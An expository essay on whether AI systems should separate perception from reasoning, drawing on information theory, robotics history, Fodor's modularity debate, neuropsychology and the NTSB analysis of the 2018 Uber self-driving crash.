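# Separating perception from reasoning in AI systems

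## What it means to separate perception from reasoning

Many artificial intelligence systems work in two steps. The first, perception, turns raw input, such as camera pixels, laser range readings or a scanned letter, into a description of what is there. The second, reasoning, combines that description with goals and background knowledge to reach a conclusion or a plan. In a self-driving car built this way, perception turns sensor data into a list of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and lanes, and a planner uses the list to decide whether to brake. Other systems do not separate the two steps. For example, a single neural network may turn pixels directly into steering commands, and whatever serves as a description inside it consists of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning.

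Both designs can work. People disagree about how much the separation is worth, and they tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether it makes the system better at its task. The second is whether it makes the system safer, because people can inspect, test or constrain one part apart from the other. The third is whether it follows a division that already exists, in brains or in the problem itself, or only copies an old picture of how minds work. The answers can differ for the same machine. A split that reduces accuracy slightly may still be worth having in a car if it makes the car safer, and a split that resembles nothing in the brain may still be good engineering.

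### Two functions and what passes between them

Take a pharmacy where a computer receives a scanned prescription and must either approve it or send it back to the doctor. Write x for the scan, f for the part that reads it, z for what f passes on (drug, dose, times per day), and g for the part that makes the decision y. Then z = f(x), and the whole system is

y = g(f(x)).

Here z is the interface, meaning whatever one part passes to the next. It could be a list of objects, a sentence, a set of scores for concepts, or a vector of numbers. An embedding is a vector that a network has learned to use in place of an input, and it has no fixed human meaning. An intermediate representation is any state between input and output, and a structured one has parts that people can read, like the dose field in this example. The two parts count as modules if each does its own job and exchanges information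 with the rest only through a limited interface. The interface must be limited because anyone can make a deep network fit the formula by cutting it after its tenth layer and labeling the halves f and g.

To train the parts separately, engineers collect scans with correct transcriptions and adjust f until it reproduces them. They then train g on transcriptions paired with correct decisions. End-to-end training needs only scans and correct decisions. The procedure measures the error L of the final output and works backwards through g into f. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside f (its weights), the chain rule of calculus gives the correction:

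∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂y × ∂y/∂z × ∂z/∂θ

The middle factor makes the difference. It measures how much the decision moves when the description moves, so f gets a strong correction for errors that matter downstream and almost none for the others. A reader trained alone pays the same price for a wrong digit in the dose and a wrong digit in the patient's postcode. With end-to-end training the postcode may go to ruin while the dose gets better. (The formula needs a z that can change smoothly. If z consists of words, the chain breaks and engineers have to use other methods.)

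But nothing in this procedure keeps z meaningful. The number in the dose field may drift away from the actual dose and still lead g to the right decision. Its decimals may also come to encode something else, such as which doctor's handwriting is on the page. Information that crosses an interface without being part of its stated meaning is called leakage.

### Four things "separate" can mean

The word covers at least four properties, and a system can have any of them without the others.

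- Separate weights: each part has its own learned parameters. Two people in a car, one reading the map and one driving, are separate in this way, and a lone driver is not. Two networks can have separate weights and nothing more, if engineers train them together, join them by an embedding and let the reasoning network see the picture as well.
- Separate training: each part learned its job without the other. An interpreter and a lawyer who have never met can work together the same afternoon, while a trapeze artist cannot change partners so casually. One network can have this property with a single set of weights, if engineers train it to label pictures and later train the same weights to answer questions about them.
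- A readable interface: what passes between the parts means something to a third person. A waiter's slip with "two soups, no cream" on it does, and a nod between two cooks who have shared a kitchen for twenty years does not. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, can write out a description of a photograph before it answers a question. One set of weights does both jobs, and the photograph stays in view throughout.
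- Restricted information flow: the later part gets what the interface carries and nothing else. An examiner who marks scripts by candidate number works like this. Engineers can impose the same restriction on one network by running it twice, the second time on nothing except a short vector from the first run, and no human need be able to read that vector.

The examiner may still recognise a candidate's handwriting. This is another case of leakage, and a reason to distinguish a stated restriction from one that holds in practice. Restrictions can also run in the other direction. A tennis line judge, for example, should call the ball without regard to who deserves the point. A module that cannot use the rest of the system's information or goals is called encapsulated. The philosopher Jerry Fodor built a theory of human perception on this property.

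These distinctions matter because the claimed benefits depend on different properties. A readable interface helps investigators after an accident, while an interface that restricts what passes through it limits how much a hostile web page can influence a planner that never sees the page. Using separate weights for perception and reasoning doesn't guarantee that the interface between them is readable or restricted.

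### What the boundary costs and what it buys

Whatever f discards, g cannot recover. Information theory has an exact form of this, the data-processing inequality. Let W be the fact that matters, say whether the doctor meant 10 milligrams or 100. The scan x depends on W, and z depends on nothing but x. Then

I(W; z) ≤ I(W; x),

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how far one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No processing of the scan can add information about the doctor's intention that the scan did not hold. The proof is short. One can count the information that x and z jointly give about W in two ways:

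I(W; x) + I(W; z | x) = I(W; z) + I(W; x | z).

Since z comes from x alone, it adds no information about W once x is known, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, and it equals the information about W that f discarded. Suppose both doses are equally likely and the scan shows which one the doctor meant. The scan then contains one bit of information about W. If f passes on only the drug's name, and the name gives no hint of the dose, g receives zero bits about W, and even the best possible g picks the right dose only half the time.

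The inequality also holds at every layer of an end-to-end network, so it doesn't prove that separation hurts. Discarding information is most of what perception is for: a yes or no about a scan of several million pixels has to lose nearly everything. The difference is that in a separately trained system a designer chooses in advance what to discard, and may not have thought of the digit that the doctor crossed out and rewrote. The inequality also doesn't measure how easy the information is to use. The pixels hold all the information in the scan, but in a form that a simple g cannot use, and a good f makes it usable. In addition, g can use knowledge that was never in the scan, such as the fact that 100 milligrams of this drug would be fatal.

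Despite this loss, separation lets engineers test the reader, f, on its own against correct transcriptions and replace it with a better one. After a bad decision, they can also compare z with the scan. If the transcription is wrong, f failed, and if it is right, the fault is in g. All of this requires z to have an agreed meaning. Replacing f with a more accurate reader can also make the whole system worse, because g may have adapted to the old reader's habitual mistakes during training.

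### Two stages at 95 percent

Suppose the reader is right on 95% of prescriptions and the decision part is right 95% of the time. The usual calculation is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the system is right about 90% of the time and has nearly twice the error rate of either part. With five such stages, the system is right about 77% of the time, and with ten, about 60%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected later, so a wrong description always leads to a wrong decision.

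Errors in the description are often not final. A dose of 1,000 milligrams for a drug sold in 10-milligram tablets is obviously a misreading, and a g with that background knowledge can send the prescription back. If g reaches the right decision on a share r of the wrong descriptions, the total accuracy becomes 0.9025 + 0.05r, which is 92.75% when r is one half. Accuracy can also rise when the two parts' failures are not independent, because if the same prescriptions cause both parts to fail, the failures overlap and the total moves towards 95%. As long as both rates are 95%, the total cannot fall below 90%, so the usual estimate of 90.25% is already close to the worst case.

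The rate for g, however, may not hold when g takes its input from f. Engineers can easily measure g on clean, human-made descriptions and then give it real ones from f, which are slightly off even when they count as correct. If g drops to 85% on those descriptions, the system drops to about 81%.

Errors do more harm in a sequence of decisions, where one mistake can lead to others. A robot that makes ten decisions in a row, each right 90.25% of the time, averages about one mistake per run if its errors are isolated. If the first mistake makes every later decision wrong too, the average is about four. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998) describes how this happens in the laboratory: one step of a plan turns out unexpectedly, the robot carries out the remaining steps in the wrong situation, and a researcher has to chase it to reach the emergency stop button. Gat argues that routines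 that never fail are impossible on real robots, so he recommends designing low-level routines that reliably detect their own failures, allowing other parts of the system to step in.

### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used the same multiplication to argue for building things from parts. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) presents a parable about two watchmakers who are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. Each watch has about 1,000 parts. The first watchmaker's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. The second builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins those in tens. If p is the chance of an interruption while adding one part, the first completes a watch with probability (1 − p)^1000 per attempt, and the second completes a subassembly with probability (1 − p)^10. At p = 0.01,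 these probabilities are about 44 in a million and nine in ten. Simon estimated that the first watchmaker would take about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

Splitting the work into parts helps here because a finished subassembly is stable, so an interruption undoes only the piece being worked on. It makes things worse in the pharmacy, where a wrong transcription passes to the next stage and looks just like a right one. A boundary between stages contains errors when something checks for them there, as Gat wanted his routines to do.

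Simon's more lasting idea was the nearly decomposable system, whose subsystems interact weakly but not negligibly. He pictured a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by flimsy partitions. Some hours after a cold start, the cubicles within each room have reached the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. In the short run each room behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends on the others only through an aggregate. A designer who puts an interface between perception and reasoning assumes that the reasoner can likewise work from a summary of what perception computes, without the details.

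Simon thought evolution would favour such systems for the reason illustrated by his watchmaker parable. He also admitted that the world might look hierarchic because we cannot understand whatever is not. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, found near-decomposability "a little optimistic", because the connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. This worry seems right for perception, since a few odd pixels make up a tiny share of an image but can still determine what a driver should do.

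### Brooks against the pipeline

Until about 1985, most robot builders took the division for granted. In the sense-plan-act design, as Gat describes it, a sensing system builds a model of the world, a planner turns the model and a goal into a plan, and an execution system carries out the plan. Information flows only in that direction. Planning was slow, so the world could change before the plan was ready.

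Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to dividing a robot's control system into a chain of sensing, mapping, planning and execution. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, pointed out that such a chain does nothing until every stage exists, and that anyone who improves a stage must either preserve its interfaces or alter the neighbouring stages. He divided the system by behaviour instead. The bottom layer connects sensors to motors and avoids collisions, the next makes the robot wander, and another makes it explore. Each layer works as soon as the ones below it do, and higher layers take control by overriding signals in lower ones. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, went further, describing robots whose parts deal directly with the world and hardly with each other, and in which the distinction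 between central and peripheral systems disappears. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, suspected that the architecture of computers had shaped researchers' models of thought, and that biological intelligence is organised quite differently.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh gave the philosophical reply in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991). He accepted that walking and tying shoelaces need no concepts, and that even a jigsaw puzzle is mostly a matter of looking in the right places. But he argued that an agent with the concept "red" can apply it to apples and to paint, combine it with other concepts, and consider cases that are not in front of it. Recalling a similar case, taking advice and imagining an alternative all depend on these abilities. Nor are concepts necessarily slow to use, since a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a fraction of a second. If Kirsh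 is right, a capable agent needs descriptions that it can recombine, but it does not follow that a separate perception module has to supply them.

Gat reports that Brooks's layered approach peaked with Herbert, a robot that fetched soda cans and has no recorded flawless run, though the task was ambitious for its day. He quotes a critique by Hartley that called the design "not sufficiently modular" because upper layers interfered with the insides of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could force a redesign of the whole controller. Brooks had made the same complaint about the pipeline. Several groups independently reached a compromise with a fast controller tied closely to the sensors, a slow planner, and a sequencer between them. Gat explains the three layers by what they store: the controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores memories of the past, and the planner stores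 predictions about the future. The layers are therefore not divided between perception and reasoning.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) from seventy years of AI history that methods that make use of growing computation, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that encode human knowledge. Deep search defeated the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess, and a similar shift followed in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models overtook systems built on phonemes and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed edge and feature detectors. Sutton argued that built-in knowledge helps at first but later stalls progress. A fixed line between perceiving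 and reasoning looks like a prime example of such knowledge, since it encodes people's beliefs about how their own minds work.

The best reply starts from Sutton's own concession that the winning vision networks still had convolution (the same small filter applied at every position of an image) and certain invariances built in. Some structure survived, so one has to ask which kinds. A boundary between two learned networks prescribes much less than a list of phonemes does, because it leaves the contents of both sides to training. A readable list of objects prescribes more, so Sutton's argument applies more strongly to it. His evidence, which includes chess and Go, also concerns only performance, so it doesn't settle whether a car maker should give up an interface that investigators can read after a fatal accident.

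Current software still uses this division. In *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks*, Mokaria, Raj and colleagues (2026) divide AI agents into perception, an "orchestrator" that reasons and plans, and action, and they compare the orchestrator to the brain's prefrontal cortex. Some of these agents call a separate tool that describes an image in words for a language model. Others feed embeddings from an image encoder into the language model, or use one model that takes in all kinds of input from the start. Mokaria and colleagues find that systems that merge the inputs generally outperform those that pass everything through language, which they attribute to information lost when the inputs are converted to words. That fits both the data-processing inequality and Sutton's expectations, but the agents differ in many ways besides their interfaces, so comparing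 them cannot show how much of the gap is due to the boundary between perception and reasoning.

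## The human mind: is perception a separate system?

When Mokaria and colleagues compare the reasoning part of an AI agent to the prefrontal cortex, they assume that the brain divides its work in a similar way. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether it does. The best-known argument for a division is in Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), and many later writers have tried to weaken, extend or replace it.

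### Fodor's nine marks

Fodor described a flow in three stages. Sense organs convert light or sound into signals. Input systems, among which he counted language comprehension as well as the senses, infer from those signals what objects or words are out there. Central systems take the results, form beliefs and make plans. He held that input systems are modules and central systems are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), an entry with a major revision in 2025, goes through his nine marks of a module:

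1. It handles a narrow range of subjects, such as faces, colours or the grammar of sentences.
2. It runs whether or not anyone wants it to. English speakers cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
3. Other parts of the mind get its results but not its working. A listener knows what a sentence meant and has no idea how the sounds became words.
4. It is fast, taking half a second or less. People who repeat speech while they are hearing it lag about a quarter of a second behind.
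5. It is encapsulated, so it cannot use what the rest of the mind knows or wants.
6. Its outputs are shallow. "Dog" and "chair" may be among them, but "proton" is not.
7. It has brain circuits of its own.
8. It can break down alone, leaving other abilities intact.
9. It develops on a regular timetable. Children use single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24.

A module needs most of these features to an interesting extent. Fodor gave encapsulation the most weight because it helps explain several of the others. A system that consults little information can finish quickly and with little computation, and one that doesn't draw on a person's wishes will run whether or not the person wants it to.

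The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn worked with a weaker property, cognitive impenetrability, which rules out only the direct influence of beliefs and desires. The McGurk effect shows the difference. People who watch a video of someone saying "ga", with the sound of "ba" dubbed over it, hear "da". Their hearing uses information from their eyes, so hearing taken alone is not encapsulated, but no belief has interfered with it. (Fodor could reply that the module here is speech perception, with both ears and eyes feeding it.)

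### Two equal lines

Fodor's position is easiest to see in the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two horizontal lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads, which look like the feathers of an arrow. The feathered line looks longer, even after a viewer measures both lines and is certain that they are equal.

Write x for the image, as before, and z for how the lines look. Let m be whatever information the visual system itself stores, and b what the viewer believes. If vision is encapsulated, then

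z = f(x, m) and y = g(z, b),

where y is the viewer's verdict. The ruler changes b from "unequal" to "equal". The verdict changes with it, since the viewer now says that the lines match. The appearance z stays as it was because b is not among the inputs of f. If b were among them and carried any weight, the lines should have begun to look more alike.

The illusion proves this for only one belief and one appearance, and it does not show that f and m are the same in everybody. Segall, Campbell and Herskovits (1966) found that Western adults were more susceptible to the illusion than adults elsewhere, that hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari were nearly immune, and that children were more susceptible than adults of their own culture. McCauley and Henrich took this as a sign that childhood experience shapes the visual system, but conceded that the findings give no evidence that a belief can alter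 how the lines look at the moment of looking.

### Why Fodor stopped at perception

Fodor thought that general reasoning could not work like this. Someone wondering whether the neighbours are away might consider the unopened post on their doorstep, the dates of the school holidays, a remark over the fence last month and the fact that their car is at the garage. Nobody could list all the relevant facts in advance, because any belief may turn out to matter. Fodor called this property isotropy. He took the idea from science, where in principle a fact of botany can constrain a theory in astronomy. He added that people prefer hypotheses that are simple and require few changes to their other beliefs, and that they can judge this only by considering all their beliefs together. A system with access to only a small store of information can't draw on any belief that might matter or weigh a hypothesis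 against all the others. Whatever forms beliefs is therefore not encapsulated, and so by Fodor's standard it is not a module.

He was pessimistic about the psychology of general reasoning. Scientists make progress by finding parts that behave in isolation much as they do within the whole system, and he thought general reasoning has no such parts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his argument requires only that reasoning be relatively global, which is hard to deny even if ordinary beliefs are less tightly connected than scientific theories.

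The philosopher Peter Carruthers avoids the argument by changing the definition of a module. In his view the whole mind consists of modules, including the parts that plan and form beliefs. He complains that many philosophers remain "strangely fixated" on an analysis that Fodor designed for input systems. Carruthers allows a module to use some outside information, but not all of it. He requires little more than that a module can fail separately and that other systems cannot access its inner workings.

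Carruthers's argument from design resembles Simon's parable of the watchmakers. Complex organisms evolve step by step, which works only if selection can alter one part without upsetting the rest. Critics answer that selection cannot change many traits independently. An animal's number of lungs, for instance, depends on the same developmental mechanisms as its left-right symmetry. Carruthers also argues that a mind that searched all its beliefs before every decision would never finish, so each system within it must have access to only some of them. Richard Samuels replied that a mind can have access to all its beliefs without consulting all of them. There is also evidence that people who do well at one kind of high-level thinking tend to do well at others, which suggests a shared general ability, though modules that share parts could produce the same pattern.

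Pietraszewski and Wertz (2022) think the two camps are talking past each other, because one means specialised function by "module" and the other means encapsulation. Egeland (2024) answered that most defenders of a fully modular mind also require each module to have its own subject matter, so a real disagreement remains. The definition still matters a great deal to whether there is a border around perception, because a module in Carruthers's thin sense is compatible with almost any exchange of information between the parts. His thesis could be true of reasoning without giving a reason to seal perception off from it.

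### What brain damage separates

Two of Fodor's marks, dedicated circuits and separate breakdown, concern the brain, and the most striking evidence for them comes from patients.

The patient L.M. developed akinetopsia, or motion blindness, after damage to both sides of her brain that included V5, an area involved in seeing motion. People with this condition tend to see moving objects as a series of stills, and a liquid may look frozen in mid-pour, according to the review *Akinetopsia*. *The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* reports that L.M. tested normal on colour and form recognition, sharpness of vision, contrast, depth, and the location and order of things she saw. Her memory was also normal, and so was her attention, apart from a general slowing. Poor eyesight or confusion therefore did not cause her trouble with motion. However, *Area V5* notes that the damage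 extended well beyond V5, and that L.M. kept a range of abilities for motion slower than 10 degrees of visual angle per second. She could even reach for slowly moving objects.

In 1988, carbon monoxide poisoning damaged an area on both sides of D.F.'s brain that is important for recognising shapes. She could still see colours and textures. David Milner and his colleagues showed her an upright disc with a large slot, which they turned to different angles. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* recounts that her reports of the slot's angle bore little or no relation to the real one. She had no difficulty putting her hand or a card through the slot, and video recordings showed her hand beginning to turn as soon as it left its starting position. In a later experiment, she could not match the slot's angle with a plaque while keeping her arm still, but she posted the same plaque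 through the slot accurately.

*The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) attributes the difference to two pathways in the brain. The ventral stream, damaged in D.F., produces what people consciously see, and the dorsal stream controls actions such as grasping. *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* describes the reverse pattern in patients with optic ataxia, who can say fluently what they see but have severe difficulty acting on it. This matters because D.F.'s case alone might only show that posting a card is easier than describing a slot.

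D.F.'s case has complications too. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* describes additional damage in her parietal cortex, part of the supposedly intact dorsal stream. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, report that she has more trouble reaching and grasping when the target is at the edge of her view. They suggest that either some movements need the ventral stream or she also has optic ataxia.

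Neither case shows a border between perceiving and thinking. L.M. lost one kind of perception and kept others. D.F. could use the slot's angle to guide her hand but could not report it, so some visual information reached her hand without passing through a description she could reason about. This looks more like the bottom layer of Brooks's robots, which connected sensors to motors, than like a chain of sensing, planning and acting. Separate breakdown is also not evidence of encapsulation, because two systems that constantly exchange information can still fail one at a time. The circuits are also less dedicated than Fodor's list would suggest. A region once thought to serve only face perception also responds to cars and birds.

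### Do beliefs change how things look?

If perception is encapsulated, wishes and beliefs should not affect it. Bruner and Goodman (1947) reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children overestimated the coins' size more than rich children did. Later researchers could reproduce such effects only when people judged size from memory. A new wave of experiments began in the 1990s, with reports that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks and that desirable objects look closer.

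In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported effects of cognition on perception, and argued that none gives convincing evidence. One of their tests is based on an old mistake about El Greco. Art historians once explained his elongated figures by an eye defect that stretched everything he saw. But the defect would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so the two distortions would have cancelled out.

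Banerjee and colleagues had asked people to reflect on an ethical or an unethical deed and then to rate the brightness of the room with a number. Those who thought of unethical deeds gave darker ratings. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment but replaced the numbers with real patches of grey. Let the room have lightness R, and suppose that thinking of a bad deed makes everything look darker by an amount d. The room then looks like R − d, and a patch of lightness p looks like p − d. The two match when

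p − d = R − d, so p = R.

If the patches look darker along with the room, the darkening cancels out and both groups should pick the same patch. People who had thought of unethical deeds still picked a darker one, so a general darkening of what they saw does not explain their answers. The cancellation is exact only if the patches darken as much as the room does, but the original claim was that the whole world looks darker.

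Testing for an effect only where a theory predicts one is the first of six pitfalls in the review. Each comes with follow-up experiments:

| Pitfall | Claimed effect | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Never testing where the effect should vanish | Thinking of bad deeds darkens the room | The effect persists when it should cancel out |
| Mixing up seeing and judging | Throwing a heavy ball makes the target look farther away | It appears when people weigh non-visual factors, but not when they report how far away the target looks |
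| Participants guess the purpose | A heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper | It disappears when researchers say the backpack holds monitoring equipment |
| The images differ in simple ways | Black faces look darker than equally luminant white faces | It persists in blurred images, even for viewers who think both faces have the same race |
| Attention shifts | The hole looks bigger to golfers who putt well | It disappears when something diverts attention from the hole during the stroke |
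| Memory does the work | Moral words are easier to see | Words about clothing show the same advantage |

These results count strongly against the particular experiments, but they show less than the article's title claims, because a flaw in every known demonstration of an effect does not prove that the effect is absent. The article's text states the thesis more carefully, as a claim about the evidence.

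In one of the critical replies the journal printed, Emily Balcetis and Shana Cole objected that a cover story only gives participants something different to guess. They pointed to a test in which people had to stand at a set distance from either chocolate or dog faeces. If chocolate looks closer, people must stand farther from it to match the distance, and few would guess that the researchers hope for this result. The design makes guessing harder, but it doesn't by itself distinguish how near the chocolate looks from how near people judge it to be.

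Firestone and Scholl compare simple shifts of attention to moving one's eyes or switching off the light, which change what vision has to work with but not how it works. They admit that they have less evidence for this pitfall than for the others. Diane Beck and John Clevenger disputed the comparison, citing brain recordings as evidence that attention can also change how vision works. When people search a film for humans or for vehicles, responses across much of the visual cortex shift towards the category they are looking for, even in V1, the first cortical area to receive most visual signals. In another experiment, the same lines were on the screen throughout, and V1 neurons carried information about different properties of the lines depending on the task.

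Researchers agree that the brain has feedback connections from higher to lower areas. Firestone and Scholl don't count these as evidence that thought changes perception, because visual areas also take part in imagery and memory, so a signal that arrives there may not be changing perception. This is a reasonable response to the anatomical evidence, but it is less convincing for the experiments on search, where a person's goal changes how neurons respond to the image in front of them. Such findings fit the philosopher E. J. Green's view that thought can influence perception, but only within strict limits.

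Expectation seems to affect perception as well, at least in hearing. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word, people who hear that the "–eel is on the axle" report hearing "wheel", and they report "peel" when the sentence ends with "orange" instead. A defender of encapsulation could say that the link between wheels and axles is stored inside the language system. But encapsulation becomes a weaker claim as the module is allowed to contain more of a person's general knowledge.

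### Perception as prediction

Predictive-processing theories go further and make expectation the engine of perception. They treat the brain as a stack of levels, each of which predicts the activity of the level below. Only the prediction error, the difference between prediction and signal, travels upwards, and each level uses it to revise its estimate. In the simplest case, with bell-shaped uncertainties, the rule is

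estimate = prediction + k × (signal − prediction), where k = σp² / (σp² + σs²).

Here σp is the uncertainty of the prediction and σs is that of the signal. A confident prediction makes k small, so the signal has little effect. The philosopher Andy Clark concluded that such theories make the line between perception and cognition "fuzzy, perhaps even vanishing".

The two equal lines are hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Suppose the visual signal indicates that the feathered line is 10% longer, with an uncertainty of 3 percentage points, while the viewer has measured both lines with a ruler and believes the difference is zero, with an uncertainty of half a point. Then k is 0.25 / 9.25, or about 0.027, and the estimated difference is about 0.3%. If the viewer's belief served as the prediction, the lines should look practically equal after the measurement. They don't, so either the theory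 is wrong or this belief never reaches the level that estimates length.

Some supporters of predictive processing accept the second possibility. Jakob Hohwy suggests that beliefs affect perception only when the input is noisy or uncertain. Zoe Drayson points out that the top level need not influence the bottom one, even if each level influences the one below it. If the theory allows beliefs to affect perception but doesn't require it, we can't tell from the theory alone whether they do.

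### Block's border

The philosopher Ned Block thinks much of this dispute is beside the point. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), he accepts that thought influences perception considerably but still defends a fundamental difference between them. In his view, perception is by its nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional. An iconic representation works like a picture or a map, whose parts stand for parts of the scene. Thought typically works more like a sentence, built from concepts that one can negate or join with "or". One can draw a cat on a mat, but it's hard to draw the mere absence of a cat, or "a cat or a dog", without adding a sign that works like a word.

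To find out which states are perceptual, Block looks for signatures in experiments. Gross, in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, lists four: adaptation, rivalry, pop-out and illusory contours. After a minute of watching a waterfall, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards. That is adaptation, and a minute of believing something doesn't make its opposite seem true. In rivalry, each eye gets a different image and the viewer sees now one, now the other. Block also uses evidence from infants, who readily look at the odd colour in a display but fail to learn regularities that involve colour. He concludes that seeing colours does not require concepts of them. (Failing to use a concept is not quite the same as lacking it, so this step is open to challenge.)

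Mental imagery is the hardest case for Block. In his reply to Firestone and Scholl, he describes an experiment by Brockmole and colleagues with a grid of 25 squares. Twelve dots appear and vanish, twelve others appear, and the viewer must find the one square that had no dot. With less than 50 milliseconds between the two sets, people fuse them and remember almost all of the first dots. At 100 milliseconds they remember about four. But if the gap is longer than a second and a half, they again remember more than 90%, because they have had time to form a mental image of the first set and lay it over the second. Here thought seems to add specific content to what people see. Block excludes such slow, effortful states from the concept of perception. This risks circularity, because excluding every state that thought influences guarantees that perception will be free of its influence. Block can avoid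 this only if format and the signatures determine what counts as perception, independently of whether thought influences it.

Other philosophers doubt that format can separate perception from thought. *Between Perception and Thought* objects that some thinking uses the same format as some perception, so Block has at best separated propositional thought from everything below it. It proposes dependence on a present stimulus as the criterion for perception instead. *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (2024) holds that much of cognition depends on iconic representations. Imagining how to turn a sofa to get it through a door is one example. Such cases don't refute Block, who claims only that thinking need not be iconic, but they make format a poor test of whether a given state is perception or thought.

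Fodor's claim was about which information can reach perception, while Block's is about the format in which perception represents it. The two claims are independent, because perception and thought could exchange information freely in different formats, or share a format and exchange nothing. The Müller-Lyer lines and the failed experiments on wishes suggest that vision is well insulated from many beliefs and desires, though the findings on attention and speech are evidence against complete insulation. These results reveal little about format, for which the evidence comes from adaptation, rivalry and the behaviour of infants. An engineer can therefore cite the human mind in favour of using two kinds of representation, or of shielding perception from most of a system's goals, but not in favour of a strictly one-way channel from perception to reasoning.

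## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018: information lost between perception and planning

In 2018 Uber was testing self-driving cars whose software worked in much the same order as the old sense-plan-act robots. One part described the surroundings, another predicted where everything would go, and a third chose the car's path. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, give her name as Elaine Herzberg. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, from about 107 metres away, and the system recorded no sensor failure during the trip.

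The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed those 5.6 seconds. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified Herzberg at each moment and where it predicted she would go.

### From a detection to a plan

The car carried a laser scanner (lidar) on its roof, eight radars and a ring of cameras. When they detected an object, the software tracked it and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then gave the object a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane. The software used the goal and the object's tracking history (its past positions) to generate possible paths for the object. If one of these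 paths crossed the car's, the planner changed the car's course or speed.

Two rules in this chain did most of the damage. The first was that a change of class discarded the tracking history. Suppose the software has recorded positions x₁ to xₙ, at times t₁ to tₙ, since the object got its present class. Its average velocity over that period is

v = (xₙ − x₁) / (tₙ − t₁).

Right after an object's class changes, the system has only one position to work from, so it can't calculate a velocity and has to base its prediction on the class alone.

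The second rule applied to objects classified as "other". The software could not identify these objects, so it had no typical goal to assign them and treated them as if they would stay where they were. An object in this class did not count as a possible obstacle unless it was already directly in the car's path.

These two rules may matter little for an object that keeps a definite class. But the system kept reclassifying Herzberg, often to "other" and back. It treated her as stationary whenever it classed her as "other", and when it switched back to a definite class, it predicted her path without using her earlier movement.

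The software also never assigned a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* makes the stronger claim that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian except near a crosswalk. One passage of the NTSB report suggests this, but elsewhere the report explains that the system could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk from a person's observed movement, as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Its training for the human operators included jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

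### The last 5.6 seconds

The table follows the NTSB's timeline. The distances are approximate, calculated from the logged speeds and two distances in the report. Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right, and the car was in the right-hand of two through lanes.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Static |
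| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 4 m | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

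Whenever the software kept the same classification long enough to build up a short tracking history, it predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along the left lane, like ordinary traffic. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified Herzberg as "other" again and found her partly in the car's path. It planned to steer around her on the right, which would make sense for a stationary object. But she was walking to the right, and within 0.3 seconds the plan had become impossible.

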